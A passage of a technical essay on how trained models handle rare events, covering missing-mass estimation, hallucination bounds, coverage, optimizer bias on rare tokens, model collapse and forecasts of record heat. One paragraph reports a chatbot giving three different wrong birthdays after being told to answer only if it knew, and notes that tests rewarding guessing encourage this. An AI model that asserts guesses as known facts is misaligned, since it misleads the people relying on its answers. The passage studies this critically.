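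The estimate can also be right on average but wrong whenever some mass is missing. In a million examples, the one-in-a-million event A has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring and the same chance of occurring exactly once. If it does not occur, the missing mass is one in a million and the estimate is zero. If it occurs once, the estimate is one in a million but no mass is missing. In the remaining 26 per cent of cases, A occurs at least twice, and both the missing mass and the estimate are zero.

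*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, meaning that the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the number of examples, n, grows. Earlier guarantees for the Good–Turing estimate concerned its absolute error, which shrinks roughly like 1/√n for any distribution. With a million examples, that error is about 0.001, which is far too large for estimating a missing mass of one in a million.

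Their proof uses a distribution in which the first outcome has probability 1/2 and the others come in pairs with total probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Within each pair, one outcome gets a quarter of the pair's probability and the other gets three quarters, in either order. Suppose two such distributions agree up to a certain pair and have opposite orders there, and the sample contains every outcome up to the first member of that pair and nothing later. The same sample can come from either distribution, so any estimator returns the same number for both. The missing mass includes three quarters of the pair's probability under one distribution and one quarter under the other, plus all the later pairs, which together have the same probability as this pair. The two true values are therefore in the ratio 7 to 5, and for at least one of them the estimate must be off by at least a sixth of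 the true value.

Such a sample has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at sample sizes of 13, 26, 52 and every further doubling. For any estimator, even one designed for this family of distributions, Mossel and Ohannessian choose the order within each pair so that the estimator fails at all of these sizes. The guaranteed chance of failure is tiny, though they did not try hard to prove a larger one. The theorem rules out certainty in the limit but does not show that estimates are usually bad.

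The relative error of the Good–Turing estimate vanishes as the sample grows if the expected number of outcomes seen exactly once grows without limit, as it does when probabilities follow a power law. If a million draws include 100,000 such outcomes, chance hardly affects the count. But if each outcome is half as likely as the one before, the expected number stays near 1.4 however large the sample is. The estimate then typically rests on zero, one or two outcomes, and its relative error does not vanish.

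Text has a heavy tail of rare words and phrases, which helped older language models that predicted each word from the few before it. These models had to assign a positive probability to word combinations absent from the training data, because a single zero would give a whole test sentence zero probability. Good–Turing estimation became one of the standard remedies. It estimated the total probability of all unseen combinations, but dividing that total among them required a further assumption.

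Mossel and Ohannessian also extend the impossibility result to continuous quantities, where the task is to estimate the chance that the next value exceeds every value so far. Engineers who extrapolate from 200 years of wind speeds must therefore assume something about the shape of the distribution's tail.

### Facts that appear only once

The missing mass has a direct consequence for language models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study "arbitrary" facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that a particular person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that the training documents are independent, contain at most one such fact each, and are all true. They show that even under these conditions, chosen to favour the model, a calibrated model must generate falsehoods, or hallucinate.

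Calibration here applies to facts rather than tokens. Among all statements to which the model gives the same probability, the average true probability must equal the model's. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated, because it gives zero probability to unseen statements, whose total true probability is the missing mass. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability in total. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

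With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the facts and the training set, Kalai and Vempala obtain

hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

where s is the Good–Turing estimate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and the fraction compares the numbers of possible true and false statements. The result assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

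The bound is useful only if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is vacuous even if half the birthdays appear only once. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the assumption of equal expected probabilities, the corresponding term grows with the number of training documents, so a large enough corpus also makes the bound vacuous.

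Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that includes questions and the answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and s now counts questions that receive a real answer exactly once in the training data. For birthdays the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

with a probability of at least 99 per cent, where δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 7.7 per cent for a million training examples and 19 per cent for a billion. They also describe an efficient method that stays calibrated and errs at a rate of at most about 20 per cent in the second case, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

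Cross-entropy is linked to the theorem through δ, the gap |Q(A) − P(A)|, where A is the event that an answer's model probability is above a certain threshold. If we multiply the model's probabilities for all answers in A by a common factor and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, at a factor of 1, is Q(A) − P(A). The slope for a single logit has the same form. If δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so training that can make this adjustment tends to remove the gap. Calibration on this one event is a weak requirement, but it is enough for the theorem.

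A model therefore lowers its cross-entropy by getting the total probability right and spreading it evenly. For a person whose birthday is missing from the data, an even guess assigns the true date 1/365 of its true probability and divides the rest among the 364 false dates. The resulting divergence is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If a fifth of the questions are about such people, this adds 1.2 nats per question to the average divergence, which no method could avoid without more information.

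The theorems do not apply to facts that follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on arithmetic, or on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. They expect some facts to appear only once even in a corpus taken from the whole web, because in power-law distributions the share of items that occur once often stays constant as the sample grows.

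Kalai and colleagues also reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They observe that a program with a database of answers and a calculator makes no errors if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is a poor model of the distribution of text. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also argues that many supposedly inevitable errors disappear when a system may decline to answer. It cites a proof that suitable algorithms can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero with enough good data.

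Further training can make a model less well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that many common tests reward guessing, because they give no credit for "I don't know". In May 2025, they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

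### The coverage profile

An infinite divergence after one unseen event suggests that the KL divergence exaggerates a model's failure. Chen and colleagues replace it with the coverage profile, the probability under P of an outcome that P makes at least N times as likely as Q does:

Cov_N = P( P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N )

The coverage profile describes how often ln[P(x)/Q(x)] is large on real data, so a low value is good. The KL divergence is the average of the same quantity over that data.

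KL divergence and coverage can rank models differently. In the three-outcome example, Q gives the rare outcome a tenth of its true probability of 0.001, so its Cov_N is 0.001 for every N from 2 to 10. Q′ is off by five percentage points on the common outcome, but none of its ratios exceeds 1.06, so its Cov_N is zero for the same N. Q′ therefore has better coverage than Q, although its KL divergence is eight times as large.

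Coverage matters most when a system draws several answers and keeps the best. If a good answer has a probability of 0.1 in the data and 0.0001 under the model, the system needs an average of 10,000 draws instead of 10 to find it. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of the task's good answers is enough for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They also prove that good coverage is necessary in general, since for every N there is a reward on which best-of-N sampling falls short of those answers by at least half of Cov_2N.

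A small divergence guarantees some coverage. For N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ KL(P||Q) / ln(N/e)

To derive this, write t for the ratio P(x)/Q(x). The function ln t − 1 + 1/t is zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else. The average of 1/t over real data is at most 1, so the average of the function is at most KL(P||Q). The function increases above t = 1, so it is at least ln N − 1 + 1/N whenever t is at least N. Hence Cov_N × (ln N − 1 + 1/N) is at most KL(P||Q), and dropping the 1/N gives the bound.

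At a divergence of 0.01 nats, at most 0.17 per cent of the data can have a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most 0.08 per cent a ratio of a million or more. At 10 nats, which is 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the bound for a ratio of 1,000 is above 100 per cent, so it gives no information. The bound falls to 10 per cent only for ratios of about 10⁴⁴ or more. Some pairs of distributions nearly reach the bound, so a better proof could not tighten it much.

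Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound of H/(4n) on the divergence of long texts, given n training texts of H tokens each. They trace it to missing mass, the total probability of events absent from the training set. Suppose one kind of prompt occurs on average once in n texts but is absent from the training set, so the model can only guess evenly between two options at each token of the answer. It loses ln 2 nats per token, or 0.69H nats on such a text, which adds 0.69H/n to the average loss per text. The bound applies to methods that must choose one model from a fixed family. A model that keeps updating its parameters as it generates a text can avoid it.

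### Why coverage improves faster than the divergence

In the yes/no example, coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. If p is well above 1/n, the data contain enough cases of A to estimate its probability within a factor of two. If p is at most a small multiple of 1/n, Q(A) may be zero, but A has so little probability that Cov_N is still small. By the rule of three, the probability that Q misses in this way is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

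Chen and colleagues prove a general version for maximum likelihood. It assumes that P belongs to the family of models. Let M(α) be the number of models needed to represent the whole family, so that every member is within α nats of one of them in its log-probability for every possible answer. Then for N ≥ 8, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and for every ε > 0, Cov_N is at most a constant times

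(1/ln N) · [ln M(ε)/n + ε] + [ln M(c · ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n

where c is another constant. Neither part contains the length of the text explicitly, although M can depend on it.

The part with 1/ln N is the fine-grained term. Its count M(ε) can be huge because it includes models that differ even slightly, but the term shrinks as N grows. The rest is the coarse-grained term, which has no factor of 1/ln N but involves far fewer models, because models count as different only if their log-probabilities differ by a multiple of ln N.

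Suppose the constants are 1, ε is negligible, δ = 0.05, and there are a million examples. Suppose also that ln M is 1,000 at the fine scale and 10 at the coarse one. The fine-grained term is then 0.000145 at N = 1,000 and half that at N = 1,000,000, while the coarse-grained term is 0.000013 in both cases. Nobody can use the formula to certify a real model, because its constants are unknown.

The proof works because the logarithm heavily penalizes errors that appear in the data. Suppose a model gives 1 per cent of texts a thousandth of their true probability. A training set of 10,000 texts contains about 100 of these, and the model loses 6.9 nats on each compared with P, or 690 nats in all. It can recover only a limited amount by fitting chance patterns in the other texts, and the fine-grained term measures how much. If it cannot recover all 690 nats, P has a higher likelihood than the model,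 so maximum likelihood would not have selected the model.

This argument fails if the training set contains too few of the affected texts, and the coarse-grained term accounts for that case. Chen and colleagues prove that this term cannot be removed for maximum likelihood. For any n ≥ d ≥ 2, they construct a family with roughly d parameters' worth of complexity for which, with probability at least one half, Cov_N is at least a constant times d/n, even when N is larger than n.

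A simpler case shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated events, each with a probability of one in a million, and a million training examples. On average, 37 per cent of the events do not occur in the training set. Maximum likelihood gives these events the lowest probability the model family allows, so about 0.037 per cent of future data will be outcomes to which the model gives almost no probability. Raising N does not change this figure until N exceeds the largest ratio the family permits. Choosing among trained models by coverage instead of likelihood can remove the fine-grained term, but a term of order 1/n remains.

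The theorem also concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, which training may not reach. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which, under plain stochastic gradient descent, poor coverage again grows in proportion to text length unless training takes more steps.

### Experiments on graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. Each graph has layers of numbered nodes between a start and a target, and many nodes are dead ends.

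In one experiment, two of the eight middle layers contained a fork. In 90 per cent of the graphs, the correct branch depended on whether the node's number and the layer's number had the same parity; in the other 10 per cent, the rule was reversed. A hidden pattern in half of the nodes showed which rule applied, but it was too hard for the network to learn. The divergence fell throughout training, while coverage was best partway through and then got worse.

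An idealised version shows how this can happen. A model that divides its probability evenly between the two rules has a divergence of 0.69 nats. Giving 0.9 to the common rule and 0.1 to the other lowers this to 0.33 nats, the lowest possible for a model that hasn't learned the hidden pattern. But Cov_5 rises from zero to 10 per cent, because every graph with the less common rule now has a ratio of 10. The average success rate rises from 50 to 82 per cent with one attempt per graph, but falls from 97 to 94 per cent with five. Lowering cross-entropy here improves results on the frequent case and worsens them on the less frequent one, even though the training data contain plenty of both.

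In the other experiment, which compared graphs with 8, 16 and 24 middle layers, the divergence grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed the same. Ninety-four per cent of the graphs had only one valid path. In another 5 per cent, half of the layers contained a fork, and the correct branch followed a rule that the network could not learn from its 512,000 training examples. The remaining 1 per cent had four forks with random choices.

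The 5 per cent of hard graphs explain the difference. If the network guesses evenly at each fork, the ratio P/Q on these graphs is 16, 256 and 4,096 at the three lengths, and they contribute 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 nats to the divergence. For any N up to 16, coverage is 5 per cent at every length, because a text counts once however badly the model fails on it.

### What coverage leaves out

These results favour cross-entropy, because minimising it can give a model that rarely underestimates the probability of typical data by a large factor, even when the divergence is very large. But the guarantee excludes a share of the data of order 1/n, and very rare events can lie entirely within that share. With a billion training examples, an event with a probability of one in a billion has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing, and a model that gives it zero probability has a Cov_N of only 10⁻⁹. If the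 event is an unusual request, a service with 100 million requests a day would receive one about every ten days.

Coverage also does not measure how much probability a model puts on things that never happen. A model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays has a ratio of 365 on the true date, so its Cov_N is zero at N = 1,000, even though 364 of every 365 dates it produces are wrong. Those errors are acceptable if a reliable checker picks the right date from many attempts, but not if someone receives only one answer.

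### Learning about rare events from common ones

However, trained models do not treat outcomes as unrelated. A network that has learned to add can give the correct sum of two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. This makes d smaller in the theorem on coverage. If a few parameters determine the probabilities of thousands of rare events, the model needs to learn only those parameters from the data.

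Mossel and Ohannessian give the example of a quantity that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each probability is the same unknown fraction of the one before. The sample average gives an estimate of this fraction, which determines the whole tail. If the true fraction is one half, the estimate from a million draws has a relative standard error of 0.07 per cent. The chance of a value above 40 is about one in a trillion, so the sample almost certainly contains no such value, but the estimate of that chance has a relative standard error of only about 3 per cent.

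This accuracy depends on the pattern continuing. If values above 25 were impossible, the true chance of exceeding 40 would be zero. But even if the pattern did continue, 97 per cent of samples of a million draws would contain no value above 25, so we usually could not tell the two cases apart from a sample of that size.

The model must also be able to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues consider two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". A model that predicts each word from only the previous two has the same input, "out of", in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

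Even a capable model can reliably estimate a rare event's probability only if the event follows the same regularities as common ones and training finds those regularities instead of others that fit the data equally well. Suppose two pump faults each occur on one day in 1,000, and the plant is in danger only when both occur on the same day. A log of 100,000 days contains about 100 cases of each fault, enough to estimate each frequency within about 10 per cent. If the faults are independent, they coincide on one day in a million, and a model can learn this without seeing it happen. But if one in 100 cases of the first fault comes from a power surge that also causes the second, they coincide about ten times as often. About a third of such logs would still contain no day with both faults, and a model that assumed independence would fit those logs slightly better than the true model would.

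## How do trained models treat rare events in tests?

To check a model's probability for a rare event, researchers need the true probability, which nobody knows for human text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this problem by using text generated by a language model instead. They trained GPT-2-medium, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's 2019 Transformer, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web. This model defines an artificial language, P, in which the probability of any sentence is easy to compute. They then trained new models on sentences sampled from P and compared each new model, Q, with P.

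Nearly every sentence in the language is rare. The probability of the generated question "so what's going to happen?" is about one in 36 million, and that of a 13-word sentence about fisheries is about one in 10¹⁸. Such sentences almost never recur, but together they make up most of the language.

In the first experiment, the new models learned from 1 million sentences. LeBrun and colleagues then drew 500,000 fresh sentences from P and computed the error on each:

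error(x) = ln Q(x) − ln P(x)

An error of −2.3 means the model gives a sentence a tenth of its true probability. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and underestimated rarer sentences more. For GPT-2-medium, the average error on the training sentences reached about zero around the fifth pass through the data, at almost the same time for common and rare sentences. On the test sentences, the average error never reached zero, and the gap between common and rare sentences stayed about the same.

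In a second experiment, LeBrun and colleagues trained the models on 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, or 30 million in all. The error fell in the early rounds and then levelled off for most of the distribution. Transformers reduced it much more efficiently than the LSTM did.

LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability in ungrammatical text, because it had not gone to the most common sentences. They corrupted each test sentence in 30 steps by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token at random. They scored the resulting 15 million sequences with the GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million sentences. The model's probabilities were too low for the original sentences, about right for lightly corrupted ones and too high for heavily corrupted ones. This pattern also held among sequences with the same probability under P.

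### How much of the underestimation is unavoidable?

Some underestimation occurs because the test sentences were drawn from P. The average of ln Q(x) − ln P(x) over such draws is −KL(P||Q), which is negative whenever Q differs from P. Every imperfect model therefore underestimates log-probabilities on average, even if its errors are unrelated to rarity.

The same is true within a group of equally rare sentences. Let B be the group, and let P_B and Q_B be the two distributions restricted to B. Then

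average error in B = ln[Q(B)/P(B)] − KL(P_B||Q_B)

Suppose a model gives half of the sentences in B 1.9 times their true probability and the other half 0.1 times. The total probability of B is correct, but the average error is −0.83. LeBrun and colleagues' averages therefore do not show that a model underestimates the total probability of rare sentences. For safety, the probability of a whole class of outputs usually matters more than that of one exact wording.

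The error's dependence on rarity is more informative, though sentence length explains part of it. A model that underestimates each token's log-probability by 0.05 nats has an error of −0.5 nats on a ten-token sentence and −2 nats on a forty-token one. Longer sentences are also usually rarer. If length were the only cause, the error would be roughly proportional to the sentence's surprise, but LeBrun and colleagues report a non-linear relation.

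The models' size cannot explain why the error levelled off, because GPT-2-medium generated the language and a second GPT-2-medium could in principle reproduce it exactly. The remaining possible explanations are the limited data and the training procedure. It is also unclear whether the error had stopped falling, because the last round increased the total data by only 1.7 per cent. If the error were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, it would have dropped by 0.5 per cent in that round, and halving it would take about ten times as much data.

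The result for corrupted text has a similar explanation. If R is the distribution of the corrupted sequences, the average error over draws from R is

KL(R||P) − KL(R||Q)

This is positive whenever Q is a better model of corrupted text than P is. A model that has not fully learned which sequences the language excludes often meets this condition. Even a small excess on each corrupted sequence can add up to a lot of probability because there are so many of them. With LeBrun and colleagues' vocabulary of 57,256 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about 1.1 million variants that differ in one token. If Q gives each variant a hundred-millionth of the original sentence's probability, the variants together have about 1 per cent of that probability.

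LeBrun and colleagues also changed how evenly P spreads its probability by dividing its logits by a number called the temperature, which was 0.85 in the main experiments. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Models trained on higher-temperature languages had smaller errors at nearly every level of rarity, and the researchers conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly. They acknowledge that their artificial languages probably have less structure than human language, which they expect to be harder to learn, partly because no network of the same design generated it.

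### Later tests

Several later studies found similar problems with rare items. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) examined models that write out graphs, such as molecules, as sequences of tokens. On four standard datasets, the missing mass was 0.132 to 0.220 for rare patterns but at most 0.008 for more common ones. The models also often got the order of frequencies wrong for the rare patterns they did generate. The rank correlation with the true frequencies was 0.26 to 0.56 for these patterns, compared with at least 0.91 for common ones. Because the estimates come from a finite sample of generated graphs, even a perfect model would have missed some rare patterns.

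Scale may reduce such errors only slowly. Larger language models accumulate errors in long texts about as fast as smaller ones, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* offers an explanation based on heavy-tailed data. If the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the number of items that occur exactly once in m draws grows like m^(1/α), so their share of the sample falls like m^(1/α − 1). A model that matches the training frequencies produces these barely learned items at the same rate. If α is 1.1, ten times as much data reduces the rate by only 19 per cent, and halving the rate requires about 2,000 times as much data. The calculation treats tokens as independent draws, and applying it to real language models requires assuming that ideas in text have a similarly heavy tail.

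### Why training is slow on rare tokens

Gradient descent pushes each logit in proportion to the absolute error in its probability, so rare tokens get weak pushes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in GPT-2-small, trained on Wikipedia text, with tokens sorted by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model on small random batches, hardly reduced the loss on the rarest groups. Adam, the usual method for training language models, reduced it in every group. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the recent size of its gradients, which makes small gradients count for more.

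They reproduced the effect with images of handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to the ten original classes, which had about 5,000 images each, so that half of the data belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent learned the original classes but made almost no progress on the rare ones, while Adam made progress on both. The gap appeared even when every update used the whole dataset, so random sampling of rare classes was not the cause.

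Kunstner and colleagues also prove a result for a simple case in which each class has its own unrelated input. If a class has frequency π, its loss ℓ after a training time t is roughly

ℓ ≈ 1/(π · t)

When the loss is small, the model's error on the class is about ℓ, and gradient descent raises the correct logit at a rate of π · ℓ. Each unit increase in the logit reduces the loss by a factor of e, so the loss falls at a rate of about π · ℓ², which gives the formula. A token with a frequency of one in a million therefore takes 10,000 times as long to reach a given loss as one with a frequency of one in a hundred. With sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π.

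*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model that predicts each token from the one before. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i. This setting favours sign descent because each parameter belongs to a single class. To reach a small error, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size, while for sign descent the number grows only with the square root. With common vocabulary sizes, sign descent is about 100 times as fast. The result is for squared error rather than cross-entropy, and sign descent loses its advantage when token frequencies fall quickly enough with rank.

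Muon, a training method that treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and gives all its independent directions equal strength, narrows the gap further. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all reached nearly perfect accuracy on questions about the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, Muon did much better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) also found a large gap between frequent and rare tokens under SGD, and a smaller one under Muon, in a model trained on children's stories.

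In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) study imbalance that developers cannot see, such as a rare viewpoint among photographs with balanced labels. They derive bounds, valid for any hidden minority, on how long training continues to favour the majority. As the minority shrinks, this period grows more slowly for idealised versions of Adam and Muon than for gradient descent.

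### Faster learning with a biased result

Adam can learn a rare token faster than SGD and still settle on too low a probability for it. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. Suppose a token appears once every N training steps. With SGD, the many small downward updates to its logit and the occasional large upward one cancel when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. RMSProp divides each update by the recent size of the token's gradients. That size is largest just after the token appears, so RMSProp shrinks the upward update the most, and the predicted probability settles below the token's frequency.

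The size of the bias follows from balancing the pushes. Let κ = N · (1 − β₂), where β₂ is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the running average forgets old gradients. A fraction s of the way through the gap between appearances, the division makes a downward push about e^(κs/2) times as large as it would be just after an appearance. Averaging this factor over the gap gives (2/κ) · (e^(κ/2) − 1), and the pushes cancel only if the predicted probability is smaller by the same factor:

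predicted probability / true frequency = κ / [2 · (e^(κ/2) − 1)]

The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1 and 0.03 at κ = 10, and a lower learning rate does not change it. When tokens arrive at random rather than regular intervals, the bias can be much larger. Near κ = 5, the formula gives 22 per cent of the true frequency, but the typical value in a simulation was about 3 per cent.

Kar then trained a small language model on 520,000 pairs of tokens from a distribution with known probabilities. The table shows the divergence from that distribution, together with the typical ratio of predicted to actual frequency for tokens that appeared less than once in 20 batches. AMSGrad is a version of Adam that divides by the largest running average so far.

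| Training method | KL(P‖Q) in nats | Predicted / actual frequency of rare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.094 | 0.80 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.124 | 0.87 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.07 |

Adam with β₂ = 0.95 assigns rare tokens about a fifteenth of their actual frequency and also has the highest divergence. Divergence is still a poor guide to this error, since Adam with β₂ = 0.999 has 1.7 times the divergence of SGD but does no worse on rare tokens. Kar attributes SGD's remaining error to incomplete training, so the differences among the first three ratios may not be meaningful.

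The downward drift that suppresses rare events was useful for the half of the vocabulary that never appeared in the data, because it also lowered the probabilities of these impossible tokens. Adam with β₂ = 0.95 typically gave each of them a probability of about 10⁻¹², compared with about 10⁻⁶ for SGD.

It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 80,000. With batches of 4 million tokens, which are more typical of pre-training, the threshold is about one in 80 million. Kar expects the bias to matter more in fine-tuning, which often uses small batches, but tested it only on small synthetic problems.

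### Heavy tails from Gaussian noise

A model's design can also prevent it from producing extreme values, however well developers train it. Many generators of images and physical data start with Gaussian noise and transform it with a function f. If f is Lipschitz, there is a constant L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. In one dimension with f(0) = 0, an output beyond x then requires noise beyond x/L, so

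P(|f(z)| > x) ≤ P(|z| > x/L)

The right-hand side falls as fast as a Gaussian tail. With L = 10, the chance of an output beyond 100 is at most about 10⁻²³. If the true probability of exceeding x falls like x⁻³, as in some insurance data, the true chance of exceeding 100 is one in a million. To match that tail, f would have to map noise of 6 to about 1,000 and noise of 7 to about 9,200, and its slope would have to grow without limit.

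Jaini and colleagues proved in 2020 that this limit applies to a broad class of normalizing flows, which are invertible models that minimise the exact cross-entropy. They proposed starting from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, and learning how heavy its tails should be. Some later flows allow a different tail for each variable. Others keep the Gaussian noise and create heavy tails in a final layer, because extreme inputs make a network hard to train.

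The limit also applies to diffusion models that turn Gaussian noise into data in a fixed number of Lipschitz steps. In 2024, Pandey and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from Student's t-distribution. They reported that their models estimated the tails of high-resolution weather data better than standard diffusion models did.

The cross-entropy may not reveal that a model underestimates rare events. If the true tail falls like x⁻³, the data have a finite variance, so even a model with Gaussian tails has a finite cross-entropy. But the ratio of the true probability to the model's grows without limit further out in the tail.

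Language models do not have this limitation, because they output tokens from a finite vocabulary, and tokens have no numerical size. A heavy tail in text means that many different items are each rare, not that some values are very large.

### Training on generated data

Rare events can also disappear when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, each training set has a million examples, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. The first training set has a 37 per cent chance of lacking the event. If the event is missing, the first model never produces it, and neither does any model trained only on that model's output. The chance that the event has disappeared rises to 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten.

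The event's average frequency over many such chains remains one in a million. Only 16 per cent of the chains still produce the event after ten generations, so in those chains it is about six times too common on average.

When generative models are trained in sequence, each on the previous one's output, rare events in the tails of the distribution disappear first. Later the whole distribution narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original. Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. Quality declined over the generations, but much less when a tenth of the original data remained in each training set.

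Critics object that developers are unlikely to throw away all their real data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive generations of models, either replacing the earlier data with newly generated data or adding the generated data to everything collected so far. In experiments on text, molecules and images, test loss rose from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. They also proved that for linear regression, accumulating data keeps the error to at most about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

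These results are evidence against the prediction of a general collapse, but a stable test loss does not show that a model preserves the tails of the distribution. If developers keep the original data, any event recorded there stays in the training set. An event absent from the original data can enter the training set only if a model generalises to it or developers collect new data that include it.

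### Record-breaking heat

Weather forecasts can be checked against real extremes, because weather stations record even those nobody predicted. Forecasters traditionally simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Learned models are now more accurate on average than these simulations, but in several studies they were worse at predicting extremes, especially record heat.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this weakness to the training loss in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Many learned models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast. If there is a 10 per cent chance of 40 degrees and a 90 per cent chance of 30, the best forecast is 31. Even a perfect model of this kind would almost never predict a record several days ahead. A single run of a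 physical model shows one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 40.

Wessel and colleagues compared models that produce an ensemble, which is a set of possible forecasts. GenCast is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from weather maps. FGN is trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For temperature, this score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of exceeding a given temperature and the outcome (1 if it was exceeded, 0 if not), integrated over all temperatures. The physics-based model in the comparison was the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, both in its raw form and with a statistical correction based on its past errors.

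The test covered land temperatures in 2022. A record was any value above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. The table gives the improvement in Brier score over the raw physical ensemble for records forecast three days ahead. It also gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. This share varied with how far ahead the forecast was made.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier's score | Records above every forecast |
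|---|---|---|
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physical, raw | – | 39–45% |

The learned models also gave records about the right total probability. In forecasts made three days ahead, records occurred 0.97 times as often as FGN predicted and about 0.95 times as often as GenCast predicted. They occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physical ensemble predicted and 0.72 times as often as the corrected ensemble predicted.

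The results depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the European centre's high-resolution forecast, which contain 795,818 record temperatures. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and the two datasets share only 317,268. Against ERA5, the learned models no longer beat the physical ensemble consistently. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the original ranking, in which the learned models did better. The learned models missed about half of the station records entirely, and the physical ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent.

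None of these models minimises cross-entropy directly, so the test cannot show how well that loss would work. Squared error on a single forecast hides extremes because it rewards predicting the average. Cross-entropy avoids this by rewarding a forecast of the whole distribution. CRPS does too, but it penalises errors on rare events even less than cross-entropy does. If the chance of exceeding a threshold is one in 1,000 and the forecast gives it zero, the expected CRPS penalty at that threshold rises by only a millionth, whereas the cross-entropy becomes infinite. FGN's good results on records therefore suggest that a model can learn about extremes from more ordinary weather, even when its loss directly penalises errors on extremes very little.

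The records in this test were also not very rare. They made up less than 1 per cent of all cases, and they came from one year and one variable, which changes smoothly from place to place. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can predict unprecedented storms or rainfall.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, a learned weather model that makes single forecasts, on data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The retrained model could not accurately predict category 5 storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still predict them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. On ordinary global weather, the version trained without any strong cyclones was about as accurate as the original.

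## Would another loss or scoring rule handle rare events better?

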